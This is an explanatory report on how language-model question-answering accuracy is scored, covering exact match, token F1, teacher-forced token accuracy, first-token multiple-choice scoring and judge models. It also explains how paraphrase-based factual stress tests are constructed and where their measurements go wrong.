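# Token-level accuracy and factual reliability in language-model question answering when questions are reworded, translated or stressed

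## What do token-level accuracy and factual reliability measure?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, and it learns facts as it learns to predict the next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model is better at continuing the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if it can supply "Virginia Woolf". People therefore ask these models factual questions, and researchers measure how often the answers are right.

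Token-level accuracy measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. Factual reliability is whether the answer is true and stays true when someone rewords the question, translates it, or adds distracting text.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using whole words. New words keep appearing, so no fixed vocabulary could include them all, and Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. One standard divides the Chinese sentence for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" into three words and another into five, while the sentence has seven characters. Any score that counts matching words therefore depends partly on how the text is divided into words.

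The model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next position, without looking up the answer at any step. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model might well give "Charles" the highest probability. Once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most likely continuation.

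Decoding is the choice of each token from the model's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures these probabilities as a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, so that a token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece, while sampling picks a random point on the line and takes the piece that contains it. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely complete answer.

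Temperature is a setting that stretches or evens out the pieces before the pin drops. The program divides each token's score u by the temperature τ:

P(token i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

In a worked example from Jurafsky and Martin with four candidate tokens, the most likely token has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, all four probabilities lie between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, which is why researchers call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

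The decoding setting matters a good deal in experiments. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models the same question 100 times at temperature 1, where the answer can vary even when the question doesn't. More frequent answers were also more often right. Under greedy decoding, the same model should always give the same output for the same text. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding when they reworded questions, so that any change in the answer came from the wording rather than random sampling. This makes the experiment less like ordinary use, where sampling is more common.

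### Scores that compare tokens, and judges that compare meanings

"Token-level accuracy" has no single settled definition, so a figure under that name means little until the reader knows which score the researchers computed.

The strictest common measure of token-level accuracy is exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the usual step before comparison, which is to ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so "Darwin" gets some credit when the reference is "Charles Darwin", but scores 0 on exact match. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses a looser rule that accepts any output containing a reference answer.

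Teacher-forced token accuracy measures how often a model's top prediction matches the next token of a reference answer. The researcher supplies the true preceding tokens at each position, so the model never writes a whole answer. Suppose the reference is "Charles Darwin" and the model's first prediction is "Alfred", which counts as a miss. The researcher then supplies "Charles" and the model predicts "Darwin". It scores one out of two, even though it might have answered "Alfred Russel Wallace" if it had written the whole answer itself.

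Multiple-choice tests can reduce the comparison to a single token. A typical prompt from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, labels the options A to D and ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. The multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead used the probability the model assigned to each true and false reference answer, without letters. The score was the share of the total probability that fell on the true answers.

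Factual correctness, by contrast, is whether an answer states the right fact, however it is worded. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" contains every word of the reference but is incorrect because van Dijk did not score. A full sentence giving Weghorst's name and the minutes of his goals is correct.

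Human readers can decide whether an answer is correct, but they are slow and somewhat expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. The judge model that Wei and colleagues used is given the answer and the reference, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". They read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with only two, though they say they made no formal study of the judge. Kamalloo and colleagues had earlier found worse results with long answers produced by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. Human readers rejected 47 of these answers because they contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT wrongly accepted 30 of the 47 when judging its own output, while GPT-4 wrongly accepted only 9. Judge models are much safer to use on short answers with one clear reference, but any figure that comes from a judge model includes some of the judge's errors.

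Researchers also use judge models to check that two questions mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues used one to screen their reworded questions.

### Correct, consistent, reliable

Suppose someone puts one question to three models, in three wordings. The answers below are invented.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*? | Darwin | Wallace | Darwin |
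| *On the Origin of Species* is the work of which author? | Darwin | Wallace | Huxley |
| Name the author of *On the Origin of Species*. | Darwin | Wallace | Darwin |

Model A answers correctly every time, Model B makes the same error every time, and Model C answers correctly for two wordings out of three.

Consistency means giving equivalent answers to equivalent questions. Models A and B are equally consistent, while Models A and C both answer the first wording correctly. Only Model A is factually reliable, because its answers stay correct across versions of the question that should not change the answer. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, include only one wording of each question, so they cannot distinguish Model A from Model C.

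Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* that a test should measure how well a model withstands variation in the prompt, as well as its accuracy.

In this report, "factual consistency" means that a model's answers agree across versions of a question. In summarisation research, it means that a summary agrees with the document it summarises. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) uses the phrase in the first sense, in a test where models answer five short questions separately and then all five again as one long query.

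A controlled change that leaves the right answer the same is a perturbation, and each changed version of a question is a variant. Three kinds matter here:

- **Rewording** keeps the language and the meaning and changes the phrasing. It is easy to do badly. Wei and colleagues note that "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so their question writers had to specify "which city" or "which company". A paraphrase that drops those words has changed the question.
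- **Translation** puts the question into another language. Nearly every token changes, and often the spelling of the correct answer does too, so researchers need a fair reference answer in each language.
- **Added text** leaves the question alone and puts irrelevant or misleading material around it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question asks which country Cunter is in. The answer is Switzerland. With the single word "England." in front of the question, a model answered "England".

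### The question sets

Five collections of questions recur in this research.

- **SimpleQA**, from Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer.
- **TruthfulQA**, from Lin and colleagues, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror.
- **PopQA**, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has about 14,000 questions that its makers generated by template from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and many of them concern little-known people and things.
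- **SimpleQuestions**, from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, has 108,442 questions that human annotators wrote, each from one fact in the database Freebase.
- **TriviaQA**, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has about 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts, with an average of six supporting documents per question.

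What a benchmark score means depends on how the benchmark was built. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Because the questions were chosen to be hard, GPT-4o's score of 38.2% in late 2024 is a poor guide to how often it erred on everyday questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources contradict each other, so even a perfect model would probably score slightly below 100%.

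TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also record whether each answer is informative. Their best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Truthfulness in this sense is a weaker property than factual correctness, so percentages for the two are not directly comparable.

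The wording of the questions also differs. PopQA uses one hand-written template for each of 16 types of fact, whereas SimpleQuestions annotators were told to vary their phrasing. The PopQA paper reports that its results were "fairly robust" to other templates. This suggests that the totals were stable, but the same questions may not have been answered correctly each time, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

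### Answering from memory or from a supplied text

A model can answer from what it learned in training or from a passage supplied with the question. Researchers call answering from training alone closed-book, and *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) describes it as question answering with no access to external knowledge. Many questions can be used in either setting. Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA as a reading test with documents attached, but Wei and colleagues count it among the closest predecessors of SimpleQA, which supplies no documents.

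A model's accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it answers from memory or with supplied text. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model in a family of small models became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their own training data. The relative gain was smaller for larger models. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, the strongest GPT-3 model in the 2022 study answered only 19% correctly from memory, and retrieved Wikipedia text helped a great deal with such questions. For well-known subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate because the retrieved paragraph could mislead them. A closed-book score and a score with supplied text therefore measure different abilities, and a wrong answer given with supplied text may come from a bad passage rather than a gap in memory.

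### Two faults to keep apart

An accuracy figure can mislead because an answer was scored wrongly. Kamalloo and colleagues describe a question about Beijing's former name for which the reference list had "Peking". A model answered "Jicheng", which is also correct, but exact match marked it wrong. An accuracy figure can also mislead even without scoring errors, because a model that answers a question correctly may answer it wrongly when it is reworded. In the table, Model C correctly answers "Darwin" in the first row but answers "Huxley" in the second.

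A better judge corrects the Beijing scoring mistake but doesn't detect the problem with Model C. Testing extra wordings reveals that problem, but it doesn't fix a bad scoring method and can produce false alarms when combined with one. For example, if a model answers "Peking" to one wording and "Jicheng" to the next, exact match marks the first answer correct and the second wrong, even though both are right.

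## How can an answer match the reference almost word for word and still be false?

Most question-answering studies score answers with the formulas for exact match and token F1 from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists ten short-answer datasets; eight use F1 and six use exact match. Both scores give every word the same weight, so the word that carries the fact counts no more than "of" or "was".

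### Exact match and token F1

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, publishes the official SQuAD scoring script. After the usual normalisation, which removes capitals, punctuation and articles, the script computes:

Exact match = 1 if the normalised answer equals the normalised reference, otherwise 0

Precision = shared words / words in the answer

Recall = shared words / words in the reference

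F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a question has several references, the script keeps the best score, and at the end it averages over all questions.

Suppose the reference is "The Treaty of Versailles was signed on 28 June 1919". Normalisation removes "The" and leaves nine words.

| Answer | True? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Treaty of Versailles was signed on 28 June 1919 | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
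| The Treaty of Versailles was not signed on 28 June 1919 | No | 0 | 0.95 |
| The Treaty of Versailles was signed on 28 June 1920 | No | 0 | 0.89 |
| On 28 June 1919 | Yes | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1919 | Yes | 0 | 0.20 |

The answer ending in "1920" shares eight of its nine words with the nine-word reference, so precision and recall are both 8/9 and F1 is 0.89. The one-word answer "1919" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/9, so F1 = (2 × 1 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.20. Adding "not" to the reference sentence makes it false but lowers F1 only slightly, because all nine reference words are still there.

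Averaging token F1 over many questions doesn't fix this problem. A model that wrote a full sentence with the wrong year every time would average about 0.89, while a model that gave only the correct year would average about 0.20. The model that is always wrong would therefore rank higher. Both models would score zero on exact match.

One wrong word lowers token F1 less when the reference is longer. If the answer and the reference both have n words and one word differs, F1 is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.89 for nine words but only 0.5 for two. NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google searches, keeps only questions with answers of five tokens or fewer, so one substituted word brings F1 down to 0.8 or less. False answers with very high F1 therefore occur mostly with long references. Token F1 also ignores word order, so "Caesar killed Brutus" scores a perfect 1 against "Brutus killed Caesar".

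Exact match is stricter, but it can still mark a false answer correct. The script deletes punctuation, so "3.5 million" and "35 million" count as a match. The reference can also be wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues found that NQ-Open gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the correct answer was "Mestizos". A model that answered "K'iche" would have been marked correct.

True answers fail exact match far more easily. Deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which no longer matches "s block". Even people scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when *SQuAD* compared one person's answer with other people's answers to the same question. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A system with 77% exact match may therefore make few real mistakes.

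### Teacher-forced token accuracy

Let y_1 to y_T be the tokens of the reference. For each position t, the researcher gives the model the question and the true tokens y_1 to y_(t−1), and records m_t = 1 if its most likely next token is y_t, and 0 otherwise. Then:

Teacher-forced token accuracy = (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_T) / T

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a tool for fine-tuning models (training them further on example answers), reports this number as "mean_token_accuracy". If each word of the Versailles sentence were one token, a model that missed only the year would score nine out of ten, or 90%. The total is ten here because this measure counts "The".

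Token-level accuracy also depends on which tokens the tool counts. By default, Hugging Face's tool leaves out the prompt when a dataset separates prompts from completions, but a developer can choose to train on the whole text. The LessWrong post *openai finetuning metrics what is going on with the loss* describes tests on GPT-4.1 where OpenAI's accuracy figure included two tokens beyond the visible answer, probably an end marker and another special token. If a model always predicts those two correctly, its accuracy on one-token answers is 67% even when every answer is wrong.

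In ordinary use, the model continues from the tokens it has generated itself, which *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022) calls free-running mode. A model that has wrongly written "The Treaty of Paris" may well go on to give 1783, a second error that follows from the first. Teacher forcing hides such errors because it replaces every wrong prediction with the true token, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out.

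Researchers call this difference between training and use exposure bias, and they have disagreed about how much it matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) measured how much generation improved when the model continued from real text instead of its own and, given the results, questioned whether the problem was serious. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate when a model continues from its own text, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next token of real text, fails to capture this. Both papers predate today's models. A short answer leaves little room for errors to build up, so for factual questions the larger concern is probably that an average over tokens can hide the few wrong ones that make an answer false.

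### How much can a token average hide?

Suppose every reference answer has 20 tokens and only one of them carries the fact. A model that always predicts the other 19 correctly and that one incorrectly has a token accuracy of 95% but gets every fact wrong.

If token accuracy is a and each answer has n tokens, the model misses n(1 − a) tokens per answer on average. In the worst case, every miss falls on the token with the fact, so the share of correct facts is at least 1 − n(1 − a). With 98% accuracy and 20 tokens, the model misses 0.4 tokens per answer, and as few as 60% of its facts may be right, or all of them if the misses fall on other tokens. To guarantee that 95% of the facts are right in answers of this length, token accuracy would have to be 99.75%.

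If 98% of tokens match the reference, the share of 20-token answers without a miss can still range from 60%, when no answer has more than one miss, up to 98%, when the misses cluster in a few very bad answers. It would be 0.98^20 ≈ 67% if each token had a 98% chance of being right independently of the rest, but that is a strong assumption. A miss may also be harmless, since a model that predicts "concluded" where the reference has "signed" has made no factual error.

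*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues against the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. Critics of language models have used that assumption to predict that long outputs must fail, since a 1% error rate per token leaves only about 37% of 100-token outputs correct. The paper proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

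Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the error rate of the remaining n − k tokens. The formula was intended for long-range coherence, but it also suits a fact that depends on a single token.

Two hypothetical models both average 98% accuracy over 20 tokens. One misses each token 2% of the time. The other misses the fact token 21% of the time and each of the other 19 tokens 1% of the time. If misses are independent, the models produce similar shares of answers with no misses, about 67% for the first and 65% for the second. Yet the first model gets 98% of its facts right and the second only 79%. A developer interested in factual accuracy should measure accuracy on the fact tokens separately, or have the model write its answer and check that.

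### What human readers found in 2023

Two studies from 2023 both found that word matching rejected many answers that human judges considered correct. The models they tested are old now, but the scoring rules are still in use.

Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 random questions from NQ-Open and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems read retrieved Wikipedia passages. The other two were InstructGPT answering from memory, once with only the question and once after seeing 64 example questions with answers. Two of the researchers marked every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those. Five of the 12 results, in percent, were:

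| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, after 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Giving InstructGPT examples raised its exact match by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from answering in the short form that the references use. The ranking also changed. EMDR² was the best of the 12 by exact match, but the human readers rated InstructGPT with examples highest. DPR beat both versions of InstructGPT on exact match and came last with the readers.

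The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Exact match scored 0.23 against the human ranking, and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, did only a little better at 0.37.

The readers accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these had the same meaning as the reference but different wording, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Another 21% answered questions that had several acceptable answers, not all of which were in the references, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references.

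In the second, larger study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had people mark five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the collection behind NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They called the dataset EVOUNA. For the four chatbots and language models, they counted an answer as a match if it contained a reference answer anywhere. They applied exact match only to DPR + FiD, a system that reads retrieved passages and gives short answers.

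| System | Natural Questions: match | Natural Questions: human | TriviaQA: match | TriviaQA: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

The gaps here are 7 to 17 points, much smaller than InstructGPT's 59-point gap on exact match. The looser rule probably explains most of the difference, because answers no longer fail just for being long.

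Wang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that word matching ranks the systems very differently from human judges, but the figures in the table only partly support that. DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 swap places on Natural Questions, and the order on TriviaQA is the same. The paper also includes a second set of human scores, which conflicts with the table and shows larger changes of rank. The figure quoted in the paper's text for DPR + FiD on Natural Questions matches the table. The human judges also kept some references that contained factual errors and marked answers against them, so the paper's "human accuracy" partly measures agreement with the reference.

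In EVOUNA, word matching rarely accepted an answer that human readers rejected. When it did, the answer usually contained the reference but negated it or used it for something else. With short references, then, word matching mostly underestimates accuracy. The opposite error, giving a false answer a high score, is a greater risk with token F1 on long references and with teacher-forced accuracy.

### When the top-ranked letter is not the answer

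Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply, and taking the most probable letter as its choice. A single-letter answer seems to avoid these difficulties, but the model never writes an answer, and its most likely first token may not be any of the four letters.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that scoring a model by its first token can go wrong. The model may be about to write "I believe the answer is A", in which case the first token is "I" and the ranking of the letters means little. Or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". If the correct option is A, this answer is scored as correct even though the model chose C.

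*My Answer is C* (2024) measured how often the letter chosen by the first-token method differs from the model's written answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small Meta model, they differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. When the example in the prompt read "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

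The scoring method can also change which model looks better. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst came last of four models on MMLU when scored by first token, with 30.2%, and second when scored by written answer, with 50.8%. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 hardly changed, at 53.2% and 53.6%, so researchers can't correct the error by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

Cappelletti and colleagues found the same unevenness in somewhat newer models. They began the model's reply for it with the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then compared the letters as before. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU and from 31.8% to 98.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions, although the phrase gave the model no new knowledge of science. Just telling the model in the prompt to answer with a letter raised its MMLU score to 70.2%.

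Most of the other models gained much less. Qwen-2-7B went from 68.9% to 69.1% on MMLU, and Llama-3.1-8B from 63.1% to 68.4%. The opening phrase sometimes lowered accuracy, as when Gemma-7B dropped from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions. All eight models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so these results provide little evidence about the size of the mismatch in the biggest current systems. A reader comparing two MMLU scores should at least check that the researchers obtained the letters in the same way.

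### Do similarity scores and judge models do better?

Instead of matching words, a scoring method can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent texts. Texts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In EVOUNA, one such score, BERTScore, agreed with the human readers' judgments on only 68% to 76% of the Natural Questions answers, compared with 80% to 90% for word matching.

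Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, report a much more favourable result. They compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of users' replies. Word overlap was below 8% for every model, but embedding similarity was above 99%, which they take as evidence that the models kept the meaning and changed the words.

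These similarity scores are weak evidence that the answers were factually correct. The questions were open-ended, a language model wrote the reference summaries, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. All four models scored between 99.1% and 99.5%, so the measure barely separates them. When the researchers used another model to test whether each answer followed from its summary or contradicted it, 86% to 90% of answers did neither. A similarity score that stays above 99% for such pairs can't show that an answer states the right fact, and it would probably barely change if an answer said 1920 instead of 1919.

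Judge models can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues found that using InstructGPT as the judge cut the number of wrongly rejected answers from 493 to 149, and using GPT-4 cut it to 137. InstructGPT's ranking of the 12 systems was also much closer to the human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.75. But it ranked its own answers to the bare questions first, accepting 77.1% of them, while human readers accepted 71.4%. It had accepted many long answers that contained unsupported claims.

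Wang, Cheng and colleagues used the same model, which they call GPT-3.5, as a judge, and it mostly made the opposite mistake. It accepted only 54% of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, while human readers accepted roughly 80%. The extra information and unusual formatting in these answers probably caused the errors. So researchers can't assume that even a single judge model always errs in the same direction.

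The judge's agreement with human readers depended heavily on the length and style of the answers. It agreed with them on 93.6% of DPR + FiD's short answers but only 69.5% of Bing Chat's, where plain word matching did better, at 82.3%. A second human reader agreed with the first at least 95.5% of the time on every system. Wei and colleagues also had good results with a judge on short answers.

Agreement also depended on the judge's instructions. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues asked it to give reasons for its verdicts, agreement on Bing Chat's answers fell to 55.6%. Asking it to reason step by step raised agreement on those answers to 80.4% but lowered agreement on DPR + FiD's answers from 93.6% to 90.2%. The judge also made plain errors, such as accepting "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy" as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the reference was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh".

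A more recent test works without a person marking every answer. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges* ("Can we trust the judges"), took 100 correct answers, each a few sentences long, and made five versions of each. The first version was a faithful paraphrase. In the other four, a language model changed more and more of the facts, until about 80% were wrong in the last version. A good judge should give each successive version a lower score.

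The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau between the amount of corruption and the score, where −1 means that the score always falls as corruption increases. Six openly available judge models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, reached between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split the answer and the reference into single claims and check them one at a time did better, at −0.94 to −0.96. One of these, RAGAS, computes precision, recall and F1 as SQuAD does, but counts claims instead of words. Its average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts left intact. Prometheus, a judge model trained specifically for grading, had a much flatter curve. It marked down some correct answers and missed errors in other answers. Larger judges were not reliably better than smaller ones.

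This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the judges. In the paper's example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The corrupted versions of the answer change the date and other details, but only the last replaces "British rule" with "Spanish rule". A judge that checks only whether the question was answered correctly should give the first four versions the same mark. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some changes leave the core fact intact, but they do not know how often. Claim-by-claim checking is better at detecting how much of a long answer is false, but the test doesn't show that it is better at judging whether a short factual question was answered correctly.

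Even on short answers, people should check a sample of a judge model's verdicts, because small error rates compound when researchers ask each question in several wordings. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers at random, a model that answered all ten wordings of every question correctly would appear to fail at least once on about 40% of the questions, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. Real judges probably repeat the same mistake on similar answers, which would make the figure smaller.

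## How is a factual stress test built and scored?

A factual stress test puts each question to a model in several wordings that all have the same right answer and counts how many answers stay correct. Each rewording must keep the original meaning, or the model may be marked wrong for correctly answering a slightly different question. If the grading is inconsistent, a change in the answer's phrasing may also be counted as a change in fact.

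Faghih and colleagues published one of the more careful tests in July 2026. They chose questions, had a model reword them, and threw out rewordings that were near-copies or changed the meaning. They then kept the decoding settings fixed, graded the answers, and compared them with the answers to the original wordings.

### Choosing the questions

Each question needs a single answer that doesn't depend on when or how someone asks it. "Who is the tallest player in the NBA?" is a poor choice because the answer may change between the model's training and the test. Questions with several acceptable answers, such as the one about Beijing's former name, are also poor choices because a harmless switch between answers can look like an error.

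Faghih and colleagues drew random samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA. They also used 989 school-level maths problems from GSM8K and 152 harder ones from MATH-500.

A random sample matters because the choice of questions affects what a failure rate measures. *RoParQ* (2025) contains only reworded exam questions that a judge model answered correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. This makes it useful for comparing models or training them to answer more consistently. But the failure rate is probably much higher on RoParQ than on the original exams, so RoParQ's rate is a poor estimate of how often rewording causes errors in general.

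### Writing the variants

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to reword the questions. They instructed it to keep each question's meaning, intent and sentiment, and added one randomly chosen cue to each request. Some cues concerned structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, while others asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. Choosing the cues at random kept the model from making the same kind of change every time. The researchers did not search for wordings that would make a model fail, so the results describe fairly ordinary rewording rather than a deliberate attack.

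Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, also tried typos, stray spaces, missing punctuation and changes of capitalization. In one of their examples, Llama2-chat 13B read a passage and wrongly answered "yes" to "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" It correctly answered "no" when the same question was in capitals.

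Another approach is to leave the question alone and reword the instructions around it. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, wrote ten versions of the instructions for each of three exams. One version told the model to reply with only a single letter, and it lowered every model's accuracy on both multiple-choice exams. Mistral Large scored 49.9% with this prompt on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and at least 59.2% in every other run. Nalbandyan and colleagues left the prompt out of most of their analysis as an outlier. It probably lowered accuracy so much because it gave the models no room to work through the question. If so, it changed the task as well as the wording.

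A model asked for a rewording sometimes returns almost the same sentence. To remove these near-copies, Faghih and colleagues divided the number of words the two versions share by the length of the shorter one, and kept only rewordings that scored below 0.8. For example, "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" has seven words. "Name the author of *On the Origin of Species*" shares five of them, so it scores 5/7 = 0.71 and passes. "Who was it that wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" contains all seven, so it scores 1 and fails. Dividing by the shorter length prevents a rewording from passing just by adding words.

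Without this filter, a test could consist mostly of near-copies and make models look steadier than they are. Near-copies can change an answer, as in the example with capital letters, but they probably do so less often than real paraphrases.

As a side effect, the filter can reject every rewording that keeps a long name from the original question. For example, "Who wrote *Alexander and the Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Day*?" has twelve words, ten of them in the title. Any rewording that keeps the full title has an overlap of at least 10/12 = 0.83, so the filter rejects it.

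Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write seven versions of each question template and required a score below 0.7 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The 0.7 and 0.8 thresholds apply to different formulas, so the lower one isn't necessarily stricter.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

Faghih and colleagues checked the meaning of each remaining rewording twice. In the first check, GPT-4.1-mini compared the rewording with the original and answered YES or NO to whether they had the same intent and meaning, with no constraints added or removed.

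The other check used a smaller model trained to recognise entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The researchers required entailment in both directions, with a score of at least 0.75 each way, to exclude rewordings that were more general or more specific than the original. Suppose a question asks who scored an *open-play* goal in a match, and the rewording asks only who scored a goal. The original entails the rewording, but the rewording does not entail the original. A one-way check could miss this difference, and a model that correctly answered the reworded question by naming a penalty scorer would then be marked wrong.

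Five people then judged whether the two versions in each of about 1,250 question pairs meant exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

These are good figures for single pairs, but rewording errors accumulate over many versions of a question, just as a judge model's errors do. If 3.1% of the SimpleQA rewordings were faulty at random, about 22% of questions with eight rewordings would have at least one faulty version. Average accuracy would change little. Strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer to every wording, could fall much further, although a slight change of meaning often leaves the answer the same.

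To test whether faulty rewordings affected their GSM8K results, Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve every rewording, which raised agreement with the human judges to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, which seems right for the weaker models. For GPT-3.5, the original answer and the most common answer disagreed on about 12.7% of questions before the GPT-5 check was added and 12.8% after. But the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each drop amounts to only about a dozen questions, but they suggest that faulty rewordings may cause a sizable share of the apparent failures in strong models.

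GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, screened them, helped grade the answers, and was also one of the 13 models tested. Its own phrasing may be easier for it to handle than for other models. The entailment model and the human judges offer some protection because they don't depend on GPT-4.1-mini, but they check only whether the meaning is the same, not whether the phrasing suits one model better.

Most studies can't have people check everything. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses an automatic generator to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 54,000 benchmark questions, because writing them all by hand would have been infeasible.

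### Why ask the unchanged question again?

If a model samples its answers and the researcher asks each version of a question only once, random variation can look like an effect of the wording. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding to avoid this problem.

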